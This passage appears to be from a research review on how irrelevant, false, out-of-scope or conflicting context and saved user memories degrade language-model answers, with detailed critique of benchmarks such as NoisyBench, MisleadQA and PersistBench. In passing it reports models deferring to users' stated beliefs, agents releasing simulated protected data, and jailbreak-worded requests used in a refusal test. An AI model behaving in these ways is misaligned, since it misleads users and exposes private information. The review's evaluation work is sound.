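A better search engine also finds the gold passage more often and returns fewer irrelevant passages. An average over the irrelevant passages alone leaves out both benefits, so it isn't a reason to choose a worse search engine. However, someone who tests a system by adding random passages will underestimate the errors it makes with its own search results.

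### Seven reasoning models

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, published the broadest of these tests in January 2026. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, has 2,766 questions from 11 datasets in four groups:

- answering from documents (SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue);
- reasoning (the logic puzzles of BBEH-Mini, the AIME 2025 mathematics contest and the science questions of GPQA-Diamond);
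- alignment, tested with multiple-choice questions on self-awareness, survival instinct and, in a dataset called BBQ, social bias;
- tool use, in the simulated retail and airline customer service of TauBench.

The models answered each question alone and then with each of three kinds of distractor placed before it: random documents, random conversations, and hard negatives, which resemble the question but don't help answer it. The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. The three document datasets already had hard negatives. For the other datasets, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote long ones, and a language model checked them in two stages to remove any that changed the question or gave away the answer. Most distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens.

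The table shows how far each model's average score fell. Lee and colleagues used a harmonic mean, and the last column shows the result for hard negatives recalculated with an ordinary average.

| Model | Score without distractors | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives | Hard negatives, ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | −9.0% | −19.6% | −38.3% | −28.9% |
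| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | −25.3% | −17.9% | −34.2% | −24.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | −15.1% | −23.8% | −30.3% | −20.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | −7.6% | −19.3% | −35.4% | −26.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | −15.2% | −16.1% | −40.5% | −36.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | −22.6% | −20.4% | −43.9% | −35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | −64.2% | −29.2% | −80.6% | −44.7% |

Every model did worse in every distractor condition, and hard negatives reduced performance the most on average. Gemini-2.5-Pro was the strongest model without distractors, but hard negatives reduced its performance more than that of the other three large models.

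The averages hide large differences between datasets. With hard negatives, Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG and from 74.8 to 25.2 on the retail tasks. It fell only from 87.7 to 83.2 on the mathematics contest, where the distractors were much shorter, and from 65.6 to 64.0 on SealQA. The dataset closest to a particular product is therefore a better guide to how that product would behave than the average is.

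### The 80% headline

The paper's summary describes a drop of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models. The figure comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that was already the weakest of the seven, and it owes a lot to the way the average works. The harmonic mean of *n* scores is

*H* = *n* / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + … + 1/*xₙ*)

A score close to zero has a very large reciprocal, so it can dominate a harmonic mean. With hard negatives, this model's score on the retail tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, and those of the other ten scores add up to 0.49, so one dataset accounts for 72% of the total. The harmonic mean is 11 / 1.74 = 6.3, compared with 32.4 without distractors. If the retail score had been 0.4, the mean would have dropped by 89%.

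Without the retail tasks, the fall is 51% instead of 81%. An ordinary average of all 11 scores falls by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. The effect of random documents on this model shrinks even more, from 64% to 25%. Losing nearly half of the average score is still serious, but it is much less than 80%. The larger models lost between a fifth and a third.

The scoring rules also distort the results. For most datasets, Lee and colleagues gave the model several attempts, often eight, and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. TauBench requires every attempt to succeed. If distractors cut the chance of success in a single attempt from 50% to 25%, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would fall only from 99.6% to 90%, while the chance of four successes in four attempts would fall from 6.3% to 0.4%. The first rule hides most of the drop, and the second produces near-zero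 scores that dominate a harmonic mean.

Two sets of figures for the Qwen models also differ without explanation. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 28.0 on MultihopRAG with hard negatives in the main results, but the untrained version scored 61.0 under the same heading in the later training experiments. The settings may have differed. The model scored 65.0 without distractors, so hard negatives lowered its score by either 37 points or 4, depending on which figure is used.

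### What random text did on its own

Lee and colleagues also claim that random, harmless text is enough to make models misaligned. They cite drops on BBQ, the test of social bias, from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1-0528. In their results table, however, both lower scores come from the hard negatives, which a model wrote to resemble the questions. With random documents, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 90.0 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 87.0. With random chats, they scored 84.0 and 85.0.

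Other scores give the claim some support. On the survival-instinct questions, gpt-oss-120b fell from 84.7 to 49.5 with random documents, and Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 84.4 to 53.7 with random chats. DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 100 with and without random documents, so the effect varies widely by model.

Random text sometimes made models safer. Lee and colleagues gave four of the models harmful requests worded to get around their safety training. With random documents in the context, Gemini-2.5-Pro refused 49.0% of them, up from 38.1%, and it didn't become more likely to refuse harmless requests. Gpt-oss-120b refused fewer of the harmful requests, 75.9% instead of 82.3%.

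Length may explain part of the loss from random documents, because the distractors added 12,000 tokens or more and the clean condition had no filler text to match. The random documents are a rough control for the length of the hard negatives. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the ordinary average fell by 7.5% with random documents and by 28.9% with hard negatives, so most of the damage from hard negatives probably came from their content. Lee and colleagues also mixed distractor types at a fixed total length, and the mixtures did more harm than any single type.

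### Agents and longer reasoning

Lee and colleagues tested the models as agents with tools such as a search function and a calculator. The agents did better than the plain models on clean questions but worse with all three kinds of distractor. The researchers suggest that agents trust the context too much, carry early mistakes into later steps, and respond to confusion by searching again, which brings in more irrelevant text. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate the three causes.

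The more closely a distractor resembled the question, the more tokens the models used for reasoning and the less often they were right. In a second test, the researchers generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. Without distractors, longer answers were better on MuSiQue and the retail tasks but worse on BBQ and BBEH-Mini. With hard negatives, they were worse on all four.

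Sorting the answers to the same question rules out one explanation, that hard questions produce both long answers and errors. But it doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the mistakes, because a model that has already gone wrong may write more to reconcile the distractor with the question. Testing for causation would require setting the length of the reasoning in advance and comparing the results.

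Search agents accumulate distractors because old search results usually stay in their context. According to *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), the context often reaches tens of thousands of tokens by the end of a run, most of them from search results and web pages.

One way to estimate the harm is to hide the older results and see whether the agent does better. *Masking Stale Observations* reports tests of this with models of 4 to 284 billion parameters and three search engines. As the agent's original accuracy increased, the improvement rose and then fell, in an asymmetric curve. So on balance, the older results hurt some agents much more than others. The improvement doesn't measure interference alone, because hiding old results also shortens the input and may remove something the agent still needs.

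*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that four leading open models also tended to stop too soon and give uncertain answers as their contexts grew.

### Larger and newer models

The latest of these studies dates from July 2026, so none of them tested models released after that. Their results for larger models offer only a little guidance on how newer ones would perform. Lee and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that the larger ones generally handled distractors better. Most of the improvement came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the 14 and 32 billion models performed about equally well. Amiraz and colleagues found that a highly distracting passage lowered the score of Llama-3.3-70B by 5.9 points, only slightly less than the 6.7-point drop for Llama-3.1-8B.

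Newer models differ in more than size, however. Both groups also reduced the losses by training models on examples with distractors, and companies may have done the same with their latest models. The figures for 2024 and 2025 models are therefore a poor guide to how many correct answers a model from late 2026 would lose when irrelevant text is added.

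## What happens when context is false, contradictory or about another case?

In the most closely matched test so far, false context changed three quarters of a model's correct answers to a particular wrong answer, while true context about another case changed fewer than a third. Adding a passage with the right answer removed nearly all the errors caused by the context about another case, but left more than a quarter of those caused by the false context.

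### When a passage disagrees with training

Early researchers on knowledge conflicts worried about the opposite problem, that models would ignore what they read. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues took questions paired with passages that answered them, and replaced the answer with a different one wherever it appeared in the passage. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the US fought in World War I, the model still answered Germany. The researchers counted this as an error because a system that answers from retrieved documents should be able to pick up facts that have changed since training.

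Their measure uses only questions that the model got right with the original passage:

memorization ratio = (original answers) / (original answers + replacement answers)

Answers that matched neither drop out of the ratio, although there were many of them.

The models were versions of T5, with 60 million to 11 billion parameters, trained to answer from one passage at a time. They gave the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on questions people typed into Google, and up to 75% of the time after training on questions about news articles. On questions similar to those in training, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest. It also rose when a less accurate search supplied the training passages. If the passage often lacks the answer, recalling the answer works better than reading, so the model learns to ignore the passage.

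Adding altered passages to the training data nearly stopped the model from answering from memory. On one set of questions, the ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that a model trained with several passages per question rarely answered from memory in the first place. Its ratio was below 3.6% on one set of questions and below 8.5% on another.

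But a model that always answers from the passage will probably also repeat false information from it. Longpre and colleagues note that the earlier tendency to keep the original answer may give some accidental protection against crude misinformation. When they replaced a date or number with something absurd, such as a person's name, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in training.

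### One false sentence or a false paragraph

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Qwen3-32B. In the simplest prompt, they stated a false claim, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital of Poland. They also tried a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the false claim. Across six kinds of fact, the passage made every model repeat the false claim more often. The median increase was 19 percentage points, with a range of 1 to 57. For Qwen3-Base-8B, the proportion of answers that repeated the claim rose from 39% to 97%.

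The passage is longer and more detailed, so length could explain some of this. To test this, the researchers kept the single false sentence and put 128 tokens about plant cells between it and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, a model from 2023, the added text raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. In one of the Ministral-3 models, it lowered the share by 39 points. Length alone therefore doesn't explain an increase that appeared in all 31 models. The biology text is an example of cross-context interference because it has nothing to do with capitals but affected whether the model answered from the prompt or from training.

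The wording of the question mattered even more. Qwen3-14B never gave the true capital when the prompt was in question-and-answer form, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of". A measure of how easily a model accepts false context may therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the model.

When the prompt repeated the false sentence once, every Pythia model gave false answers between 85% and 97% of the time. When the prompt instead denied the claim, saying that the capital was *not* London, the largest Pythia model chose the false capital over the true one 9% of the time, down from 51%, while the smallest chose it just as often as before.

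Larger models tended to rely more on what they had learned in training, partly because the small ones had learned less. Several small models couldn't name the author of any book in the test, even without a false claim in the context. All the models received plain text without the usual chat markers and could use at most ten tokens to answer, which left reasoning models no room to reason.

### The Nebraska minimum wage in 1997

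*MisleadQA*, published in October 2026, pairs false and out-of-scope context on each of 959 questions. One of them asks for Nebraska's basic minimum wage on January 1, 1997. There are three possible passages, each a single sentence:

| Passage | Date stated | Wage stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | January 1, 1997 | $4.25 |
| Out-of-scope | January 1, 1998 | $5.15 |
| False | January 1, 1997 | $5.15 |

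The model chooses between $5.15 (the lure), $13.50, $4.25, $5.85 and "Insufficient information".

The 959 questions include 400 about state minimum wages and 367 others whose answers depend on a date or place, such as who was prime minister of India on a given day. The remaining 192 are about namesakes, such as two places called Adams Township in different counties of Ohio. Two annotators checked each of 150 items, and all but one were built as intended.

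Wang and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters: three sizes of Qwen3, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. Unaided, each model answered between 388 and 512 of the questions correctly. The table shows what happened to those answers when the researchers added context, averaged over the six models. The rows with a gold passage leave out the very few questions that a model got wrong with the gold passage alone.

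| Context, in order | Correct | Lure | Abstained | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope only | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% | 1.7% |
| False only | 17.9% | 75.4% | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| Gold, then out-of-scope | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Out-of-scope, then gold | 98.3% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Gold, then false | 95.2% | 3.9% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| False, then gold | 58.9% | 38.1% | 2.7% | 0.3% |

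Adding the gold passage reduced the lure rate to 0.9% when the other passage was out of scope and to 21.0% when it was false, averaged over both orders. This is probably because only the false passage contradicts the gold one. A model only needs to match the date to rule out an out-of-scope passage, but when two passages give different wages for the same date, nothing in the prompt shows which is false.

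### How much did the models know?

The 29.3% average depends heavily on one model. Out-of-scope context led OLMo-2-13B to the lure 72.8% of the time, almost as often as false context did. The other five models had rates from 16.4% to 26.1%, averaging 20.6%.

The type of question mattered too. When given out-of-scope context, models gave the lure in 73.6% of cases on the namesake questions but only 7.6% on the questions about places that didn't involve minimum wages. The models had probably learned much less about the namesakes. Unaided, they answered 22% to 38% of those questions correctly, when picking one of the four values at random would give 25%. They answered 72% to 85% of the questions about places correctly. Many of their correct answers about namesakes were therefore probably lucky guesses, and a model that is guessing would plausibly choose the only number in its context.

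Wang and colleagues checked for this by rearranging the answer options on 200 questions. When they kept only the questions that a model got right under three different arrangements, the lure rate fell from 27.7% to 18.4% for out-of-scope context and from 71.1% to 55.3% for false context. Without OLMo-2-13B, the rates averaged over the three arrangements were 9.5% and 56.3%. So if a model reliably knows an answer, a true statement about another case probably changes it about one time in ten, while a false statement changes it more than half the time.

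### Noticing that a passage doesn't apply

A model might choose the 1998 wage because it failed to detect the year. The researchers tested this by asking the models, in separate requests, whether each passage applied to the question. The models accepted all the gold passages and 96% of the false ones, which was correct because the false ones also concern the right case. But they rejected only 62.4% of the out-of-scope passages, even though each one states the date, place or name it is about. Gemma-3-12B rejected 194 of 200, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 65.

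Even when models had judged the passage inapplicable, they chose the lure 20.3% of the time, compared with 66.1% when they had judged it applicable. OLMo-2-13B again raised the average by choosing the lure on 62% of the questions where it had rejected the passage, while the other models did so on 7% to 19%. Because judging and answering were separate requests, a model may have detected the mismatch in one and missed it in the other. A system that asks a model to check whether each passage applies could therefore still get the wrong answer if it leaves the rejected passages in the context.

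The test is simpler than most real use. Each passage makes one claim and states what it applies to, whereas a clause on page 12 of a contract may not name the client. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that their results understate the problem. The effect of the multiple-choice format is less clear, since it shows the model both the lure and the right answer. The researchers also turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode and tested no model above 32 billion parameters.

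### Newer and larger models

Zhou, Chen and colleagues tested larger models on false context in *RAG-Stress*, also in October 2026. They took passages that answered a set of questions and changed one statement in each so that the passage supported a wrong answer. The correct answer to one question is *Tomb Raider*, but the edited passage supports *Uncharted*. They tested each model under two instructions. The strict one told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, and the soft one let it overrule them from its own knowledge.

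The table shows how often models gave the lure on trivia questions they had answered correctly without documents, averaged over three placements of the false statement.

| Models | Strict instruction | Soft instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 22.3% | 7.5% |
| All seven models tested through an API | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% |
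| Four models trained to search | 48.0% | 37.6% |

The large models clearly resisted false context more than the small ones did, but a false statement still changed about one in ten of the large models' correct answers when the instructions allowed them to reject it. The results under strict instructions are harder to interpret as failures, because a model that gives the false answer is following those instructions.

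These rates are well below the 75.4% in *MisleadQA*. Better models don't fully explain the difference, since even the small models in *RAG-Stress* had much lower rates. The questions may have been easier to answer from training, and only one statement in each passage was false, so the rest may have pointed to the right answer. Each model's rate is also based on a different set of questions, so small differences between models mean little.

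The models trained to search did worst, perhaps because their training rewarded them for relying on what they found. Zhou and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

Reasoning seems to help, but not always. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning models did better than general ones under most kinds of conflict. In one setting, where the conflict was in written text rather than structured facts, 9 of the 12 models tested lost more than 40% of their accuracy.

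When a model acts as an agent, missing a conflict can affect its actions as well as its answer. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2, in simulated tasks with tools. The agents had to correct false facts, notice inconsistent identities and resolve conflicts between dates. No model did all three reliably, and some missed conflicts led to wrong tool calls or to the release of simulated protected data.

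### The effect of order

In *MisleadQA*, all six models were more easily misled when the false passage came before the gold passage. The lure rate was 38.1% in that order and 3.9% in the reverse order. For Qwen3-14B, the rates were 51.5% and 0.4%.

Search results usually appear in order of rank, so a false passage at the top could outweigh a correct one below it. But the prompt in *MisleadQA* puts the question before the passages, so the first passage is also the one nearest the question. The experiment can't show whether being first or being nearest the question matters.

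Other tests don't support a general rule that models favor the first statement they read. In *RAG-Stress*, a false statement did the most harm near the end of a passage. On the trivia questions with the strict instruction, the average lure rate was 37.0% at the end, 31.4% at the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. Fouilhé and colleagues found that Pythia-2.8B chose the false capital in 92.5% of cases when the plant-cell text separated the claim from the question, but only 40.7% when the claim came directly before the question.

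Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, found that six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3, used earlier material more than later material. They gave each model up to 50 sentences about a topic and asked it to describe the topic. The descriptions drew most on the first quarter of the sentences and least on the last. Shuffling the sentences barely changed this, so the tendency of articles to put important facts first doesn't explain it.

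The models also received 20 sentences, half of them false. Llama 3.2 90B relied less on this context when the false half came first. The context supported 64.4% of what it wrote, compared with 74.4% when the true half came first. The difference for GPT-4o was under 3 points. The score counts statements drawn from false sentences as supported too, so a high score doesn't mean that the description was correct.

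The direction of the effect changes with the layout, so a developer can't assume that one position is safe and has to test both orders in the actual prompt.

### When sources disagree with one another

Real search results are usually more complicated than one true sentence paired with one false one. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected Google results for 458 questions, about nine per question. Trained annotators then classified how the sources disagreed. The researchers argue that each type of disagreement calls for a different kind of answer.

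| Relation between the sources | Example question | Expected response | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | A direct answer | 161 |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | The partial answers combined | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | A neutral account of the debate | 115 |
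| Outdated information | How many countries recognize same-sex marriage? | The most recent figure | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | The correct answer, ignoring the false source | 5 |

The five models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, stayed close to their sources. With an ordinary prompt, the search results supported 90.5% to 98.5% of their factual sentences. But only 59.4% to 68.3% of the answers handled the disagreement in the expected way, as judged by a model that agreed with human raters 89% of the time. The best model handled conflicting opinions as expected in 36.2% of cases. It often gave only one side, or gave several but strongly favored one.

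An answer can be well cited and still be wrong. One answer about *Prison Break* gives April 4, 2017 as the date season 5 premiered, then May 30, 2017 as the date it came out, and cites a source for each. Both sentences match their sources, but only the first date is correct, because May 30 is when the season ended.

When the researchers told the models which type of conflict they faced, the share of appropriate answers rose to between 87.6% and 90.6%. The models had more trouble identifying the type themselves, and the best one named it correctly for 65.3% of the questions.

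Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, point out that many automatic checks treat the sources as a single body of text, so a claim passes if any document supports it, even if another contradicts it. Their method compares each claim with each document separately. In answers from GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B to 100 contested questions, they found that between 51% and 54% of the claims were supported by at least one document and contradicted by at least one other. Prompting the models for more balance made little difference.

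*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces *RAMDocs*, a set of 500 questions that mixes several kinds of conflict in the same context. One question asks when Michael Jordan was born. Some documents are about the basketball player, born in 1963, and others are about a professor of the same name, born in 1956. One document gives a false date, 1998, and another is irrelevant. In *MisleadQA*, the question specifies one namesake, and details about the other can mislead the model. Here the question could refer to either man, so a good answer gives both 1963 and 1956 and leaves out 1998.

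On average, a question has 2.2 valid answers and comes with 5.5 documents, of which 1.7 are false or irrelevant. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one. With all the documents in one prompt, Llama-3.3-70B got 32.6% right, GPT-4o-mini 25.0% and Qwen2.5-72B 20.6%. MADAM-RAG, a method in which copies of a model debate the documents, raised the best score only to 34.4%. The scoring is strict, since an answer that gives only the basketball player's birth year is marked wrong, as is one that gives 1998.

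The researchers then used 200 questions to test two causes of failure separately in Llama-3.3-70B. When three documents supported one valid answer and only one supported the other, the model was more likely to omit the less common answer, and its score fell by up to 8%. Increasing the number of false documents to three lowered the score by 46%. The false documents agreed with one another, like the repeated sentence that overwhelmed the Pythia models, so copies of an error can look like independent support for it.

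### When is following the context right?

Longpre and colleagues counted "Taiwan" as the right answer and "Germany" as the wrong one, while the scoring in *MisleadQA* would do the reverse. Neither is mistaken, because the first tests whether a model can take in new information and the second tests whether it can keep a correct answer when its context is misleading.

A model should follow a passage that is newer than its training data. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a report that Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 World Cup final. A model should also follow a document when the question is about the document itself. If a user asks what notice period a draft contract sets, the model should give the number in the draft, even if that number is a typing error. *Task Matters* (2025) found that the effect of a conflict between context and training depends on the knowledge the task requires,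 and argues that no single balance between the two suits every task.

This makes a general instruction to trust the documents risky. Zhou and colleagues tested such an instruction separately with two small models and 500 questions. False passages replaced correct answers more often under the strict instruction than under the soft one, by 14.0 points in one model and 9.7 in the other. Any increase in how often the models used accurate passages to correct their own mistakes was too small to distinguish from zero. Under the opposite instruction, to use only material that applies, the models in *MisleadQA* abstained more and lost some correct answers.

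A source's apparent authority isn't a reliable guide either. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026), a study of what happens inside the model, shows that how authoritative a claim appears can change whether the model accepts it. Authority may help to separate true statements from false ones, but it doesn't show whether a statement applies to the case in question. For example, client B's signed contract is as authoritative as client A's, but its terms don't apply to client A.

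Falsehoods are easy to plant in experiments but may be rare in practice. Cattan and colleagues found naturally occurring misinformation in only five of their 458 questions, compared with outdated information in 62 and sources that were each right about something different in 115. They chose questions likely to produce conflicts, so these rates don't apply to everyday searches, and a company's own files may contain more errors. But if this pattern is typical, true statements about another date or case are a much more common hazard than false ones, though each does less harm.

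In *MisleadQA*, nearly all of that harm occurred when the gold passage was missing. An assistant that works with private files would be in the same position if its search step found client B's contract but not client A's. A's notice period wouldn't be in the model's training data, so the model should abstain. The main results don't cover this situation because they include only questions the model had answered correctly unaided. The closest evidence comes from the namesake questions, on which the models seem to have had little relevant knowledge. Out-of-scope context led them to give the lure as their answer to these questions 73.6% of the time.

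## Does material from other projects, users or conversations leak in?

In tests, assistants often bring saved memories and other users' conventions into answers where they don't belong. The highest published rates come from cases designed to provoke this, so they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

### How unrelated material ends up together

Many assistants add all of a user's saved memories to every conversation. If a user has mentioned a divorce, a peanut allergy and a dislike of meetings, all three are in the context when the user asks for a cover letter.

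Other systems search the stored material and add only the entries most similar to the new question. As with search results, the unrelated entries they retrieve tend to be hard negatives, such as the same question from someone with different needs. In a shared workspace, the assistant may see everything that anyone has asked it, and an instruction one person gave for one task can look like a standing rule.

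Access controls determine which entries the assistant may read, but an entry that a user is allowed to see may still not apply to that user's question. Shared memory also creates a privacy risk. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk and found that even state-of-the-art models didn't reliably withhold information from users who had no right to it.

### What PersistBench tests

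Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 500 cases, each with a question and a list of 4 to 16 memories about an invented user. In 200 cases, the list includes memories from other areas of the user's life that the answer doesn't need. Another 200 test whether models defer to beliefs the user has expressed, and the last 100 test whether models still use helpful memories.

In one leakage case, the user asks for help designing a character for a punk band in a comic book. According to the memories, the user is a corporate brand strategist who worries about having sold out, collects vintage typewriters and recently banned band T-shirts at work. Models gave the character the user's corporate career, typewriters and inner turmoil. In another case, the user asks what to do about a friend who has become distant and said, "I just need some space to figure things out." The user's former partner had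 used the same words to end their relationship, and the breakup influenced the models' advice about the friend.

Models failed almost as often when the question and a memory shared only a broad theme (47.4% of cases) as when the question repeated a distinctive phrase from the memory (52.5%).

The table shows results for eight of the models and the median for all 18. A case counted as a failure if any of three replies failed, except in the last column, which uses one reply. The second column gives the leakage rate for a single reply.

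| Model | Leakage, one reply | Leakage, any of three | Deference to beliefs, any of three | Failed to use helpful memories fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning) | 1.5% | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 7.0% | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 24.0% | 49.5% | 97.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 32.0% | 59.0% | 96.0% | 59.0% |
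| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5% | 59.5% | 100.0% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 55.0% | 86.0% | 100.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 76.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% | 12.0% |
| Median of all 18 | 28.0% | 53.0% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

A model can have a low leakage rate without being good at judging which memories to use. GPT-4o leaked in only 13% of cases, but it also failed to make full use of helpful memories in 53%, so it may have paid less attention to memories in general. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked in 18% and failed to make full use of helpful memories in 2%, which is better evidence that a model can tell helpful memories from ones it should ignore. Llama-4-Maverick did badly on both measures.

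### Why 53% isn't an everyday rate

Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that make models fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a list of memories and a question, and three other models answered. A judge model scored how badly the memories had leaked into the answers, and the search focused on variations of the worst-scoring cases. This produced 875 leakage cases. They then tried the best candidates on three more models and removed near-duplicates, which left 251. Human reviewers discarded those that seemed unnatural or didn't fit the test.

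The filtering made the test harder. Across five models, the average leakage rate was 15 points higher on samples taken after filtering than on samples taken before it. Two of the 18 models also helped select the leakage cases, Llama-4-Maverick in the search and Qwen3-235B in the filtering, so their rates may be somewhat inflated relative to the other models.

Counting the worst of three replies raises the rates further. The median leakage rate for a single reply is 28%, about half the headline figure. Llama-4-Maverick's rate rises from 32% for one reply to 59% for three. If its replies had failed independently, the three-reply rate would have been 69%, so its failures were concentrated in certain cases.

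The judge also overcounts leakage. A human annotator checked 52 replies and considered 20 of them failures. The judge flagged 25, and the annotator agreed with 17 of those, so the judge wrongly flagged 8 of the 32 acceptable replies. It can't be wrong that often for every model, because GPT-5.2 failed only 4% of the cases. On deference to beliefs, the judge's errors nearly balanced out. It counted 30 failures in 50 replies, and the annotator counted 31.

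Some of the disagreement is probably about what users want. In one test case, a user asks for deep-sea documentaries, and the model has a stored memory that this user nearly drowned and is afraid of deep water. The researchers count it as leakage if the model mentions the phobia, but some people would appreciate the warning.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the rates. Six annotators compared replies from eight of the models, and their preferences correlated with the automatic ranking at about 0.9 for both leakage and deference. To estimate everyday rates, researchers would need a sample of ordinary conversations, or at least users' reports of mix-ups.

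### Do the memories cause the failures?

To check that the memories were responsible, Pulipaka and colleagues took 50 cases of each type, kept the questions and replaced the memories with those from other cases. Depending on the model, leakage fell to between 2% and 20%, compared with 4% to 59.5% for the original memories, and deference fell to between 6% and 42%, compared with 59% to 100%. The original rates seem to be for all 200 cases, since 59.5% of 50 isn't a whole number, so the size of the drop is approximate. But for most models it is far too large to be due to the choice of cases.

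The swapped memories may also give a better idea of everyday leakage because they are mostly irrelevant to the question, as a real user's memories usually are, and nobody chose them to tempt the model. But the test lists are short, and Hannoon and colleagues note that a real system may accumulate hundreds of memories about a user. A longer list would offer more chances for an accidental connection.

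The failures didn't depend much on the exact prompt. Rewording the questions made little difference for most models, and replacing the ChatGPT-style system message with one modeled on Claude's or Gemini's had no consistent effect. Leakage also persisted in longer conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 64% of 50 single-question cases. When the same questions came at the end of a conversation, at least one reply leaked in 66% of the conversations that led up to the question naturally and 70% of those that began on an unrelated subject.

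### Deference to stored beliefs

The figure of about 97% for deference is harder to interpret, because the memory in these cases is usually about the same subject as the question. The memory interferes only if it changes a part of the answer it has no bearing on. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a memory that the user is a cardiologist. The assistant can reasonably use more technical language when explaining a new treatment guideline to this user. But if the user prefers treatment A and the patient's test results favor treatment B, the user's profession shouldn't change which treatment the assistant recommends.

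PersistBench applies a similar rule, under which a memory may change the style of an answer but not its facts or moral judgments. Not all of its cases are clear violations. In one, the user asks which signs of conflict to explain in a book chapter about couples. According to the memories, the user is writing a book called *Cosmic Signature Alignment*, which argues that the positions of the planets determine whether two people are compatible. Models that answered in terms of astrology failed. Astrology can't predict whether a couple will get along, but the question may well be about a chapter of that book, in which case an answer based on psychology would be less useful to the user.

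In a separate test, five models answered all 200 belief questions without any memories, and the judge still counted about 30% of the answers as deferring to the user. Some of this is a general tendency to agree. But the judge could see the memories even when the model couldn't, so it may have counted answers that matched the user's beliefs by coincidence. Deference above this 30% baseline seems to come from the memories.

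Even accurate, relevant memories can mislead a model. In a small paired comparison by Ning and colleagues that used only such memories, accuracy fell from 96.0% without them to 77.3% with them. Of the answers that had been right, 19.4% became wrong, and all of these wrong answers followed the memory. A filter for false or off-topic memories would not have removed any of the memories involved.

### Reasoning, size and newer models

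Reasoning had no consistent effect on leakage. Kimi-K2's reasoning version leaked less than its ordinary version (49.5% vs. 61.5%), while Qwen3-235B's leaked more (91.0% vs. 76.0%). Larger models didn't reliably leak less either. The 120-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS leaked more than the 20-billion one, and Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters leaked about equally. Each comparison covers only two model families, so a general trend could still exist.

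Small differences between models mean little, because the same model's results vary when someone repeats the test. In a February 2026 rerun for Inspect Evals, a public test collection, Llama-3.3-70B leaked in 25.0% of the cases from Pulipaka and colleagues, up from 17.5% in the original study, and GPT-OSS-120B leaked in 53.0%, down from 59.5%. GLM-4.7 leaked in 47.0% of cases in the original study and 58.5% in Hannoon and colleagues' tests.

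Those tests, published in August 2026, covered seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. With all the memories in a plain list, leakage averaged 56.2% and deference 96.5%, close to the medians in the original study. Most of the seven models were also in the original study or closely related to models that were, so these results are weak evidence about progress.

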